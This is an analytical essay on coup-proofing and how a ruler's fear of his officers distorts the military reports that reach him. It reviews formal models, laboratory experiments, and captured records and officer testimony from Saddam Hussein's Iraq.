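# Coup-proofing and the military information that reaches rulers

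## What coup-proofing is and how it can distort military reports

A coup is the seizure of a state by a small group of people who already hold positions inside it, nearly always with soldiers taking part or at least standing aside. Coup-proofing is the set of measures a ruler takes so that his armed forces cannot or will not overthrow him. Scholars developed the idea largely by studying the Middle East. According to *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then Hafez al-Asad took power there, Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, and both were still in office twenty years later, after military defeats.

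The people who stage a coup already belong to the state, whereas rebels in a civil war come from groups that the government has shut out of power, as *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016) points out. The officers who could remove a ruler also tell him how his wars are going, and most of what he does to control them changes who writes military reports, who reads them, and what happens to anyone who brings bad news.

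### The measures

Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, compared Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria and found five elements of coup-proofing in all three. Rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people bound to them by family, tribe or religion. They built a second armed force beside the regular army. They set up several internal security services with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another. They encouraged technical skill in the regular officer corps, and they paid for all these measures.

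A ruler can give relatives the key commands and the palace guard, but he has to recruit a large army from people he trusts less. The lower ranks of one division hold about 10,000 men. To fill them from a single community with Iraq's age structure, he would need every man aged 20 to 39 in a population of more than 70,000.

Counterbalancing means keeping rival armed forces that can block a coup by the regular army. A rival force needs heavy weapons, loyal men and a position near the capital, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. In Quinlivan's account, it should also report to the ruler outside the defence ministry's chain of command. The Saudi government sent the regular army to distant bases near the borders, and the National Guard had garrisons between the army and Riyadh. The security services also have their own channels to the ruler. One observer of Asad's Syria thought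 that only three or four security chiefs had the right to telephone the president.

Sudduth uses the term more narrowly, for measures that reduce an army's ability to carry out a coup, and excludes pay and privileges that make it less willing to attempt one. She also finds mixed statistical evidence on whether the measures prevent coups. This report uses the wider sense, because an officer whose income depends on the ruler's favour may have as much reason to please him as one who fears arrest.

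### Why a ruler accepts the cost

An army strong enough to protect a ruler from his enemies may also be strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A ruler who fears his officers could keep his army weak, or do without one, as Costa Rica does, but most rulers face enemies that rule this out. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) begins with Machiavelli's version of the problem, in which an able mercenary captain will pursue his own greatness and an incompetent one will ruin his employer. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine) adds that an army can also fail a ruler without moving against him, by declining to fight an uprising or a rebellion.

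McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma is less severe than it appears, because officers who seize power must then face the same foreign enemy themselves. In their view, it becomes serious when the army knows more about that enemy than the ruler does, because the ruler then cannot tell how strong an army he needs. An information gap is therefore part of the problem that coup-proofing is meant to solve, and it exists before the ruler changes any commands.

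### Inside the army

Quinlivan mostly describes what rulers build around the regular army. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, examines four activities within it that almost no army can avoid or hand to civilians: promotion, training, command, and information management, her term for how an army gathers information and shares it between units and up the chain of command. She contrasts two ideal types.

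| Activity | Army organised for conventional war | Army organised to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Merit decides, and officers who perform badly lose their commands | Loyalty, family or sect decides, and proven skill in battle can harm a career |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, in small and large units | Few large or live-fire exercises, above all near the capital |
| Command | Field officers decide a good deal, under one clear chain | Headquarters decides even tactical matters, chains overlap, and officers change posts often |
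| Information management | Units share information with one another and with political leaders | Units share little, officers distort what they send upward, and informers watch them |

The right-hand column makes sense to a ruler who fears a coup, even if it looks perverse to others. Such a ruler worries that an officer who wins battles will gain followers, that a large exercise will give him a pretext to move tanks, and that two commanders who meet to compare the day's fighting may be discussing the president instead. Talmadge places Iraq for much of Saddam's rule, Argentina under the junta of 1976 to 1983 and the Soviet Union of 1937 to 1941 near this type, and North Vietnam, Israel and the United States near the other.

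Talmadge and Quinlivan disagree about training. Quinlivan argues that it makes regular officers less dangerous to the ruler, because a trained officer sees how much force he would need to beat the guard and brings more units into the plot, which raises the chance that someone will reveal it. Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups usually limit training because skill makes the army dangerous. If Quinlivan is right, a coup-proofed army can have many officers who understand a defeat but don't report it. Talmadge's argument implies that many of them may not understand the defeat at all.

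### One report, three ways to spoil it

Suppose a battalion attacks a ridge and fails. Its artillery fired late, the enemy had far more machine guns than anyone expected, and 100 men are dead or wounded. The battalion commander's account should pass up the reporting chain, through brigade, division, corps and general staff, to the ruler. Coup-proofing can distort such a report in three ways, each sufficient on its own.

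The brigade commander may simply be bad at his job. He owes his post to a cousin in the palace and has never planned an attack with artillery. He reads the account, misses the significance of the late barrage, and concludes that the battalion lacked spirit. He believes what he reports, so punishing lies or rewarding honesty would not stop this false conclusion from reaching the ruler.

Fear distorts reports differently, because the officer knows the truth. Talmadge expects a "shoot the messenger" climate in armies organised to prevent coups, in which officers hesitate to report what they think their superiors do not want to hear. Minor distortions can compound even if no one invents a victory. In a hypothetical case with 100 casualties, if the battalion and each of the four headquarters above it cut the reported figure by a tenth, the ruler hears of 59, and each officer can tell himself that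 he made only a small change. Officers may also describe a failed attack as a reconnaissance that met resistance.

Even when officers are competent and report honestly, separate chains of command can keep their information from being combined. For example, a regular battalion may attack a ridge after a guard division on the next ridge has watched the enemy bring up machine guns for a week. The division reports to the palace, the battalion reports to the defence ministry, and the two commanders know it is risky to be seen talking. Every report is accurate, but no staff officer compares them, and the next day another battalion attacks the same ridge. The separation can extend even to major operations. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Quinlivan thinks regular and guard units can still work together when trusted commanders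 have time to plan, but that their coordination breaks down when events move faster than information can pass between them.

Overlapping security services could, however, make a ruler better informed than a democratic leader who depends on one general staff, because a service that hates the army has every reason to tell him what the army left out. Brooks (2008) supports this objection in *Shaping Strategy*, which examines how relations between political and military leaders affect a state's judgement of its own strategy. Brooks expects the worst results where a leader and his generals disagree deeply and share power, since the generals then guard what they know. A leader who distrusts his generals but clearly dominates them can use oversight to get more of the facts from them, but he loses frank debate about what the facts mean.

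I would not dismiss that, but it probably covers less than it seems to.

The security services that Quinlivan describes watch for disloyalty. An informer in a battalion can tell the palace that the commander cursed the president after an attack, and he may count the dead correctly, but he has not been trained to notice that the artillery fired late. A second channel therefore helps more when commanders soften their reports than when they misjudge what happened. It may also make commanders more afraid, since they know that the informer is there.

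### Events, capabilities and outcomes

The account of the ridge is a battlefield report. It describes something that has already happened, so it can eventually be checked against bodies, prisoners and lost ground. A capability assessment, which judges what one's own or an enemy's forces can do, is harder to check. In peacetime the main evidence about one's own army comes from exercises and inspections, so a ruler who forbids large exercises removes evidence that even a brave and able officer would need to judge it. A forecast of a war's outcome is even more uncertain, because it combines assessments of both sides with guesses about allies, neighbours and luck. Brooks stresses that nobody can fully know the outcome of a war beforehand. If a ruler loses a war he expected to win, his wrong forecast is therefore weak evidence that anyone misinformed him.

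In Egypt's 1967 crisis with Israel, President Nasser had much better information about Israeli troop movements than about his own army. He received a report that Israel was sending forces to the Syrian border, soon learned that it was false, and escalated anyway. Brooks writes that Nasser admitted he went to war with a poor idea of how badly his army would do.

Nasser's escalation also shows that a ruler can receive accurate information and set it aside. In such a case the reporting chain has not failed, and a more candid general would have changed little. Other rulers organize their governments so that unwelcome information seldom reaches them. Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, argues that leaders weigh good information against political security, and that many knowingly choose institutions that inform them less well but protect them from their own officials. In Jost's cases, Chinese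 diplomats privately questioned how grave the Soviet threat to Mao's China was, and Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate an advance into Kashmir, but these doubts did not effectively reach their leaders.

A weak army also doesn't prove that its ruler is poorly informed. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the guards and to two divisions that it held back, and sent other divisions into the opening assault with older equipment. Quinlivan treats this as a military disadvantage of arming the regime's protectors first. It could have arisen even if Asad had known exactly where every tank was.

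### What would count as evidence

Officers hide failures even in armies whose rulers don't fear a coup, for example because they want promotion or have been selling the army's fuel. Brooks finds serious failures of assessment in American planning for the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and traces them to relations between civilian and military leaders in a country where coups are not a serious concern. Blaming coup-proofing for a false report from a dictator's army therefore requires evidence that the distortion came from the ruler's fear of his officers, or from measures taken because of that fear.

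A ruler's fear of a coup cannot be observed directly, as Talmadge concedes, so she proposes judging it by how weak the regime's institutions are and how troubled its history with the army has been (past coups, an officer corps inherited from a former regime, a social divide between rulers and officers). Both can be assessed without looking at how the army handles information, which keeps the argument from being circular. But states with weak institutions also tend to be corrupt, so researchers comparing countries may mistake the effects of bribery for those of coup-proofing.

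Changes within one army are stronger evidence, because much else stays the same. Talmadge (2013) makes this kind of argument about Iraq in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*. Information management and performance in battle both changed late in Iraq's war with Iran, after Saddam came to see the threats against him differently. The order of events matters because a defeat can lead to both false reports and a purge, by giving officers something to hide and the ruler a reason to fear them, and a purge that comes after the false reports cannot have caused them.

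What officers conceal, and from whom, also helps to distinguish between the explanations. A careerist hides his own failures but readily reports his neighbour's, and a corrupt quartermaster falsifies stocks and the number of men on the payroll. Neither has much reason to withhold the position of an enemy machine gun from the unit next to him. Fear of a coup becomes the better explanation if officers keep back even harmless, useful facts like this, and do so most in units close enough to the capital to threaten it. An order forbidding contact between commanders, with the danger of conspiracy as the stated reason, is stronger evidence, as is a record from the time in which an officer explains that he softened a report to avoid seeming disloyal. The same explanation from a general after the ruler has fallen is weaker evidence, because he then has a motive to blame the ruler for losing the war.

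## Formal models and laboratory experiments on loyalty and competence

A formal model can show whether fear of a coup, without corruption or careerism, would be enough to leave a sensible ruler badly informed, though it cannot show what any particular ruler did. It also does not rely on the recollections of people defending their reputations after a lost war. The simplest version needs only a few numbers.

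In a simple model, a ruler decides whether to attack a neighbour without knowing whether his own army is strong or weak, which are equally likely. Attacking gives him a payoff of 10 if the army is strong and −10 if it is weak, and staying out gives him 0. Without advice, his expected payoff from attacking is 0. He then appoints an adviser who judges the army correctly with probability a, and he attacks only when the adviser calls it strong. He attacks with a strong army with probability a/2 and with a weak one with probability (1 − a)/2, so the advice is worth 5a − 5(1 − a) = 10a − 5. An adviser who is right 90% of the time is worth 4, and one who is right 60% of the time is worth 1.

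The able adviser is worth 3 more than the loyalist, but he may help to overthrow the ruler, who would lose 50 in a coup. Since 3 is 6% of 50, the ruler does better with the loyalist, who poses no such danger, if the able adviser raises the risk of a coup by more than six percentage points. A rational ruler can therefore choose the loyalist even when his advice is only a little better than a coin toss. If losing power means death rather than exile, and the ruler would therefore lose 100, the limit drops to three points. If the loss from a coup is still 50 but the war is a matter of survival, with 100 to gain or lose, the limit rises to sixty.

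All of this assumes that abler advisers are more dangerous. The link between ability and betrayal needs an explanation, since many clever officers are loyal and many less able ones join plots.

### Why ability can make an adviser dangerous

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin presented a formal model of loyalty and competence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In the model, the vizier knows more than the ruler about the threats the ruler faces, so he can judge when betrayal would benefit him. In a Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. Their *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) builds a longer theory around a more general version of the argument.

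In each period of the model, the ruler faces an opponent and may be vulnerable. He can take a precaution that lowers his payoff but always saves him, or do nothing and lose power if he is vulnerable. He cannot tell whether he is vulnerable, so he appoints an adviser who receives a signal about it. The adviser's competence, θ, is the probability that this signal is correct, and it lies between one half and one.

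An adviser whose signal shows no danger has no reason to lie. If the signal shows danger, he can warn the ruler and collect his wage, w, or he can say that all is well. If he lies and the ruler falls, the opponent pays him a reward, R. If the signal was a false alarm, however, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and imposes a punishment, π. The reward depends on how close the adviser is to the opposition, and the ruler cannot observe it.

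A lying adviser is therefore betting on his own signal. If q is the probability that the ruler is vulnerable in any period, Bayes' rule gives the smallest reward that makes the bet worth taking:

R* = w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

As θ approaches one, the second term disappears. An adviser who is certain that the ruler will fall does not fear punishment, so he will betray the ruler for any reward larger than his wage. A less able adviser with the same signal has to worry that it is wrong, which deters him from betrayal. Egorov and Sonin make the reward independent of ability, so their result does not rely on clever people being greedier or having more friends in the opposition. They note that a positive link between reward and ability would only strengthen the result.

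To illustrate the ruler's choice, suppose he is vulnerable half the time, the wage is 1, the punishment is 19, and the possible rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, so small rewards are more common than large ones.

| | Adviser right 90% of the time | Adviser right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at which he starts to lie about danger | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Chance that he misses a real danger | 5% | 10% |
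| Chance that he sees a real danger and hides it | 9% | 2% |
| Chance that the ruler loses power | 14% | 12% |
| Chance that the ruler pays for the precaution | 40% | 48% |

The less able adviser makes twice as many honest mistakes, but he lies so much less that the ruler is safer with him. However, he also leads the ruler to take more precautions, many of them needless. If a precaution counts as a loss of 10 and losing power as a loss of 30, the abler adviser is slightly better, because the ruler's expected loss is 8.2 with him and 8.3 with the less able one. If losing power counts as a loss of 40, the expected losses are 9.6 and 9.5, so the less able adviser is slightly better. Egorov and Sonin prove that, in general, the more a ruler has to lose, the less able the adviser he picks.

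A ruler may be able to reduce the problem by appointing several advisers, much as he might create overlapping security services. When Egorov and Sonin add a second adviser with his own signal to their model, each adviser has to consider what the other will report, and corrupting either one takes a larger reward. The ruler can then appoint more competent advisers, although higher stakes still push him towards less competent ones.

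In this model, the adviser reports on a threat to the ruler's hold on power and may lie about it. The model applies only indirectly to a war against a neighbour. A ruler who chose mediocre advisers to be safe at home has the same advisers when he considers an invasion, and their loyalty does not help him judge it. Egorov and Sonin say that they have no theory of war, and they attribute the disastrous invasions they list to inner circles that failed, without any treason, to foresee or explain the consequences. Their mechanism therefore accounts for officers who are sincerely wrong, but it does not explain why an officer who knows that an attack has failed would hide it from a ruler he has no wish to overthrow.

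### How repression raises the stakes

So far the ruler's stakes have been fixed, but in the longer theory they depend on what he has done to his opponents. The winner of a power struggle decides whether to kill the loser. If he spares the loser, he will probably face him again. Killing him may bring a period with no challenger, but from then on everyone knows that the winner kills his rivals.

That reputation cannot be undone, so a leader who has it gains nothing by sparing the next loser and always kills him. An opponent who has never killed a rival will also kill such a leader after defeating him, because he would be too dangerous if he returned to power, unless he is likely to die soon of natural causes. After one act of repression, a later loss of power therefore means death. The ruler responds by choosing more loyal and less able advisers, and wrong decisions become more likely. Egorov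 and Sonin call the result a degenerate autocracy. The more effectively repression prevents challenges, the less able the advisers become, except on paths where nobody represses.

For some parameter values, peaceful paths are possible in which losers survive and sometimes return to office, and rulers can risk appointing competent subordinates because defeat isn't fatal. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once. An equilibrium in which every winner kills also exists for all parameter values, since a leader who expects to be killed anyway loses nothing by killing first. Two similar dictatorships can therefore end up with very different advisers, and the theory doesn't predict which outcome each will reach, so it is hard to refute with a single case. For example, Franco brought competent reformers into the Spanish government in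 1957–59, almost two decades after he won the civil war. Egorov and Sonin respond to this case by pointing out that repression had fallen sharply beforehand.

A better test is whether the quality of advisers declines after repression increases, and recovers if a ruler becomes less afraid of what will happen to him out of office, as Egorov and Sonin's theory predicts. The invasion of Ukraine cannot test the theory by itself. Egorov and Sonin circulated an earlier version, *A Theory of Degenerate Autocracy* (2023), more than a year after the invasion began, so they knew the outcome they were explaining. What Putin's advisers knew and told him is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

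### Able generals with small budgets

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that a ruler needs mediocre generals. In their model, a general's ability multiplies the resources he commands, so halving an army's tanks and doubling its general's ability leaves its strength unchanged, both against a foreign enemy and against the ruler. A ruler who finds his army too strong can weaken it by appointing an incompetent general or by keeping the able one and buying fewer tanks. The second option costs less for the same degree of safety because an incompetent general wastes expensive tanks. The ruler therefore always hires the most able general he can find, preferably from a group that already does well under the regime, and controls him through the budget.

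The general's loyalty also depends on the enemy's strength. In the values McMahon and Slantchev use for their graphs, ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present privileges are worth 0.25, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.30. If his army is four times as strong as the palace's defences, a coup succeeds 80% of the time. Whoever holds power afterwards must still defeat the foreign enemy or lose everything. Against an enemy half as strong as his army, the general wins two times in three, and a coup is worth 0.23 to him while loyalty is worth 0.17. Against an enemy somewhat stronger than his army, he wins 44% of the time. A coup is then worth 0.06 and loyalty 0.11, so he stays loyal because he may lose to the enemy whatever he gains from a coup.

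A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can calculate how large an army to give the general without making a coup worthwhile. If only the general knows, the ruler may underestimate the enemy and build a loyal army that is too weak to win. He may also overestimate the enemy and build an army that is strong enough to overthrow him and has no serious enemy to deter it from trying. Even when he expects a strong enemy, he limits the army for fear of a coup, so it may be too small if the enemy does turn out to be strong.

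McMahon and Slantchev support their view with the careers of Iraq's high command. If Saddam had tolerated able generals only because he needed them against Iran, he should have removed them once the war ended in 1988. Of the 27 men other than Saddam who held senior commands in 1987 and 1988, 11 kept their posts and 8 were promoted. Two retired, two died, and McMahon and Slantchev could not trace the other four, who may have been purged. These figures count against a crude version of the trade-off in which dictators always prefer incompetent generals. But they cover only a few years and a small number of men, and they don't show what the commanders told Saddam.

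The model also assumes that a ruler can see how able his generals are. McMahon and Slantchev concede that Saddam could not at first, because he began the war believing that a good member of his Baath Party would make a good commander. They treat this as a mistake that the war corrected. But coup-proofing tends to restrict the exercises and distort the battle reports from which a ruler would learn this, so the assumption is least safe in coup-proofed armies, where the trade-off between loyalty and competence matters most.

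The two pairs of authors disagree largely because they mean different things by competence. McMahon and Slantchev object that competence in the 2011 vizier model has nothing to do with beating the enemy. A similar objection applies to their own model, in which the general fights but never advises. He knows how strong the enemy is and the ruler does not, but he never reports it. A ruler can offset the threat from a gifted commander by taking away some of his tanks. The nearest equivalent for a gifted adviser would be to withhold information from him, as rulers do when they split their armies into separate chains of command, but that makes his advice worse.

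Paine changes a different assumption in McMahon and Slantchev's model, that a general who loses to the enemy is left with nothing. That may be realistic when the enemy is a foreign army bent on conquest, but a professional army can often survive a change of government at home, because the new rulers need soldiers too. This makes it easier for the army to stand aside during an uprising, the second kind of disloyalty in Paine's account. He argues that dictators fear able armies mainly for reasons other than the risk of a coup. *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, a related paper by Paine, models a dictator's choice between a personalist army, tied to him, and a professional one that puts down outsiders more efficiently but may let them take over.

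If Paine is right, a growing threat does not necessarily push a ruler towards competent officers, since it may also make desertion more attractive to them. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, also links dictators' preference for incompetent subordinates to those subordinates' prospects elsewhere. The reward that tempts the adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model is a similar outside option. In all of these models, it is dangerous for a ruler to depend on people who would do well without the ruler. This would affect the information rulers receive even if no officer were plotting, because an army that is considering standing aside has good reason to hide this until it does so.

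### Rulers and messengers in the laboratory

People may not behave as the models assume. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, Bausch (2018) built two models with Nouri al-Maliki's Iraqi government in mind and had people play them for money. In each round, every group fought a war under a general chosen by its leader. Group members shared the result equally, so a leader who passed over the best general reduced his own earnings. In some groups the general could attempt a coup, in others the members elected their leader, and in the rest the leader could not be removed.

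Leaders who faced coups were more likely than the others to choose a loyal general over an abler one. In Bausch's second game, generals gained skill with every battle, even a lost one, and leaders who faced coups were more likely to rotate their generals before any of them grew too strong. When the best general came from the leader's own subgroup, the leader did not have to choose between loyalty and ability. Leaders under threat of a coup then chose that general 92.4% of the time, compared with nearly 100% in the other two conditions. Bausch suspects that some of them had stopped trusting a general from their own subgroup who had already tried to overthrow them. Individual players could affect the results considerably. In one comparison, a single person made six of the elected leaders' 21 poor choices.

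In Bausch's games, leaders weakened their own side even though nobody disagreed about the enemy's strength. Bausch counts this against McMahon and Slantchev, who argue that the dilemma is serious because of such disagreement. The comparison is not quite fair, because his games focus on whom the leader appoints, whereas the ruler in their model keeps an able general in check mainly through the general's budget.

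Bausch designed the games to make coup-proofing less tempting than it is in real life. War was certain, which made a good general valuable, and a deposed leader kept what he had earned from the war. Real rulers might therefore go further than his players did. But laboratory subjects, who in research of this kind are usually students, have no relatives to promote, no memory of the last coup, and no risk of being killed if they lose. The experiments can establish the direction of the effect among people who are new to the problem, but not its size in an army. They also did not test candour, because the generals did not have to tell the leader anything.

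Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu reported eleven experiments on reactions to bad news in *Shooting the Messenger* (2019). In one, people who heard that they had done badly in a random draw disliked the person who told them, even though that person had no influence on the result. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, and it was associated with a belief that the messenger had bad motives. It was weaker when people knew that the messenger meant well.

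A low rating for likeability is much less serious than arrest, and none of these people feared a coup. Officers anywhere may therefore have some incentive to hold back bad news, which is another reason not to blame every softened report on coup-proofing. The finding about motives suggests how coup-proofing could make the problem worse, since a ruler who already suspects his officers of disloyalty would find it harder to believe that an officer who reports a defeat means well.

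### A model of accumulating lies

Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, assumes such fear and asks how its effects build up over the years. In his model, a dictator has a plan, for example for steel or grain. The gap between the country's actual position and the plan is v, and the part of that gap that his advisers conceal is e. The dictator sees only the difference, v − e. If the harvest is 20 million tons short and his advisers hide 18 million, he believes it is 2 million short and tries to correct only that much.

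Two equations describe what happens next:

dv = α(e − v) dt + σ dW

de = −k g(e, v) dt

In the first equation, the dictator's orders close the part of the gap he can see at speed α, while random shocks such as bad weather (the σ term) keep pushing the country off course. His corrections draw the actual position towards e, the level of failure his advisers are already hiding. In the second equation, the advisers hide more as things go wrong, at a rate that depends on k. The function g is never negative, so the amount they hide never falls. Putkaradze explains that an adviser who suddenly became honest would make the situation look much worse overnight, and would have to admit either his earlier lies or his incompetence.

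If the advisers start out honest, the gap between the country and the dictator's plan shrinks roughly tenfold in the first year or so. Then the gap and the lies grow together. After 150 months the country is several times further from the plan than when he took power, but the figures he sees still look tolerable. More elaborate methods of control don't solve this. Averaging the reports of ten advisers doesn't either, because they all drift in the same direction. The system becomes more stable if advisers can take back small lies while the country is close to its plan, so that the change passes for ordinary fluctuation.

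Putkaradze compares the model with Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940, a period for which both inflated official figures and lower Western estimates exist. He treats the official figure as the plan and the difference between the two figures as the gap, which the model's curves follow fairly well. This match supports the model less than it may appear to, because he estimated some of the parameters from the same grain figures that the curves are supposed to match. He chose only α and k beforehand, on rough grounds (an order takes about two months to carry out, and democracies tend to replace their leaders after eight to ten years). The fitted curve also begins in 1924 with almost 10 million tons of concealment, whereas the model assumes that advisers are truthful at first. A smooth upward trend in exaggeration from almost any cause might have produced a similar match.

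The official figures were propaganda as well as information, so their inaccuracy does not prove that Stalin believed them. Putkaradze relies on a historian's argument that Stalin's writings of 1932 and 1933 show he did not know the true size of the harvest. Putkaradze's equations could not settle the question, because he assumes in them that the dictator never doubts a report.

### Can a ruler discount flattery?

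Real dictators seldom take their officers' reports at face value. A ruler who knows that his officers flatter him can discount what they tell him. If he discounts it by the right amount, it is not clear that the flattery harms him.

In a simple model, five ranks stand between a unit and the ruler. Each rank suppresses bad news with probability 0.2 and passes good news on unchanged. If the army is weak, the chance that the ruler hears of it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The other 67% of the time, he receives a reassuring report, the same one he receives when the army is strong.

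Suppose the ruler initially thinks weakness and strength equally likely. Out of 200 such situations, the army is weak in 100, and the ruler learns of the weakness in 33 of those. He receives a reassuring report in the other 67 and in all 100 cases where the army is strong, so the army is weak in 67 of the 167 cases with a reassuring report. A ruler who understands his officers will therefore put the chance of weakness at 40% when he receives such a report, rather than the zero he would infer by taking it literally, and his estimate will be correct on average over many reports. The objection is correct as far as bias is concerned.

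Discounting good news does not recover the information lost through the five ranks, because the ruler knows that some reassuring reports are false but cannot tell which. In the earlier example, where an attack gains or loses 10, a ruler with perfect information would attack only with a strong army and gain 5 on average. The ruler with five timid ranks attacks whenever he hears good news and gains an average of 1.6. Although each officer passes on four pieces of bad news out of five, the five together lose about two-thirds of the information's value. The ruler would do about as well with a single honest adviser who is right 66% of the time.

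The ruler can recover some of the lost information by changing how reports reach him. If a second chain of five ranks reports to him independently, and both chains send good news, the chance of weakness falls from 40% to 31%. If a single officer with the same habits reports good news to him directly, the chance is only 17%. On these assumptions, shortening the chain helps more than duplicating it, provided that the officer who reports directly understands what he sees.

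Lost information can also make a ruler too cautious. If the loss from defeat were 20 instead of 10, a 40% chance of weakness would keep him from going to war even after good news, including whenever the army was strong and his officers were telling the truth. A ruler who properly discounts his officers' good news will make more mistakes, missing some wars he could have won and starting some he will lose, but he will not systematically overestimate his chances. Egorov and Sonin's ruler is of this kind. He knowingly accepts mediocre advice, much like the leaders in Jost's account who choose institutions that inform them less well.

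In the example, the ruler goes to war after every reassuring report, and in 40% of those wars his army turns out to be weak. Historians who studied only his defeats would find a false reassurance before each one and might conclude that he was deluded, although his beliefs were accurate on average.

Explaining overconfidence therefore requires a further assumption. The ruler may want to believe good news, or he may have been too optimistic before any report arrived. The assumption most relevant to coup-proofing is that he underestimates how frightened his officers are. If he thinks each rank suppresses bad news 5% of the time, when the true figure is 20%, he will put the chance of weakness at 18% after a reassuring report, when he should put it at 40%. Even an intelligent ruler could make this error. If he received fairly honest reports in his early years and has since turned to purges and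 repression, he may still trust his officers as much as before, although they now fear him more. The reports that would correct his estimate have to pass through the same five ranks.

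## Captured records and testimony from Saddam Hussein's Iraq

American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003 and seized his government's records, including recordings of his meetings with ministers and generals. Historians can use these records to compare some of what Iraqi officers told Saddam with what was happening to their units, whereas the models rely on assumptions about how reports differ from the facts. Saddam is also a good test of the idea that a ruler may underestimate how badly fear distorts his officers' reports, because he relied on fear throughout his presidency and was still confident going into his last war.

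### The documents and the witnesses

The main study is U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). The American military commissioned it to learn how the Iraqi side had seen its campaign, and a small team under the researcher Kevin Woods spent two years on it. Woods and two co-authors published excerpts in *Foreign Affairs*. According to *Saddam's Delusions*, the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of those excerpts, the team used interviews with dozens of captured leaders and hundreds of thousands of official documents.

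Woods later led interviews about Iraq's earlier war with Iran for the National Intelligence Council, an American government body. *Project 1946* (Woods, Murray and colleagues, 2007) records 16 hours of formal discussion with Lieutenant General Ra'ad Hamdani, who in 2003 had commanded a corps of the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of Saddam's army. *Saddam's War* (Woods, Murray and colleagues, 2009) is the book version of those interviews. *Saddam's Generals* (Woods, Murray and colleagues, 2011) contains a further interview with Hamdani and interviews with four other senior officers from the army, navy, air force and military intelligence.

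These sources differ a good deal in what they can prove. A letter from a minister to Saddam is direct evidence of what the minister told him. A recording of Saddam addressing his officers is weaker evidence of what he believed, since he may have been trying to encourage or frighten them. Post-invasion interviews are weaker still, because many of the speakers were prisoners, some had war crimes to hide, and all of them knew how the war had ended. Many notes in the 2006 study cite only a "classified intelligence report" and a month. Most of these reports are interrogations by people outside the project, and readers cannot check them.

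Woods and colleagues expect deliberate bias and selective memory in the Iraqis' testimony. They named their work Project 1946 after the year American historians began interviewing defeated German generals, and they point out that some of those generals used the interviews to distance themselves from the crimes of the regime they had served.

A less obvious weakness of this evidence is its reliance on Hamdani. He supplied several of the best-known scenes in the 2006 study, and in most of them he is the officer who tells the truth while others flatter. He also helped the team with its later interviews of other veterans. Woods and colleagues found him a consummate professional, and he may be entirely honest, but his stories do not independently corroborate one another. The details in the 2006 study also vary. In one passage Hamdani is alone among his peers in objecting to a plan for the defence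 of Baghdad, while in another several officers voice doubts at the same meeting.

### The war with Iran

Saddam invaded Iran in September 1980, a little over a year into his presidency. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command, he decided to do so at a holiday resort without consulting his advisers. Woods and colleagues conclude that neither the civilian nor the military leadership began the war with a clear strategic vision. Talmadge describes the Iraqi army of the next two years as organised to prevent coups: promotion depended on party and family ties, Baghdad decided small tactical matters, and neighbouring units shared little information. Iraqi troops needed weeks to take the border port of Khorramshahr, failed to take nearby Abadan, and lost Khorramshahr in May 1982. Saddam executed officers for failures in these years, which gave others a reason to conceal later ones.

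A story set in 1982 is often used to show what happened to Saddam's frank advisers. In it, Saddam asks his ministers for candid advice, the health minister suggests that he step down until peace has returned, and the next day the minister's wife receives his body in pieces. U.S. Joint Forces Command relates this as fact, but its only source is a classified June 2004 report of an account by the head of Iraq's weapons industry, who was a relative of the dead man. In another version, Saddam dismisses the minister some weeks after the meeting over a death from a faulty medicine, and the minister is arrested and killed later.

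The difference matters because, in the second version, the other ministers would not have seen a colleague die the day after an honest answer. They might have connected the death to the answer only later, or not at all. The story could still have frightened officers who heard its simpler form years later. Rumours about executions were common among senior officials and could keep people quiet even when they were inaccurate.

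In February 1986 Iran captured the Fao peninsula, at the southern tip of Iraq, after Baghdad had misread Iranian strategy. In Talmadge's account, the prospect of losing the war now threatened Saddam more than his own officers did, and he loosened his control. He expanded the Republican Guard, promoted more officers on merit, allowed large rehearsals and gave field commanders more say. The units freed from the old restrictions now shared information with one another, and their commanders could tell headquarters about problems with less fear of punishment. In April 1988 these units retook Fao within two days, and they won several more battles before the ceasefire that summer.

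Iraqi culture and schooling had changed little since 1982, so they cannot explain the improvement, and coup-proofing is the likelier cause of the earlier failures. The improvement also shows that Saddam could learn. Woods and colleagues thought he sometimes learned faster than Iran's leaders, who trusted in revolutionary spirit until the end.

However, the victories of 1988 are a poor measure of how much more honest the reports had become, because Iraq also used chemical weapons on a large scale and Iran was exhausted. Iraqi intelligence also improved during the war, and Hamdani's interviewers date its satellite support to March 1985. Satellite pictures of Iranian troops are useful even when Iraqi officers are afraid to report honestly. But Iraq had that support almost a year before Iran surprised it at Fao, so better information about the enemy was not enough. Officers still had to interpret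 it correctly and persuade Baghdad to listen.

### What Saddam concluded from 1991

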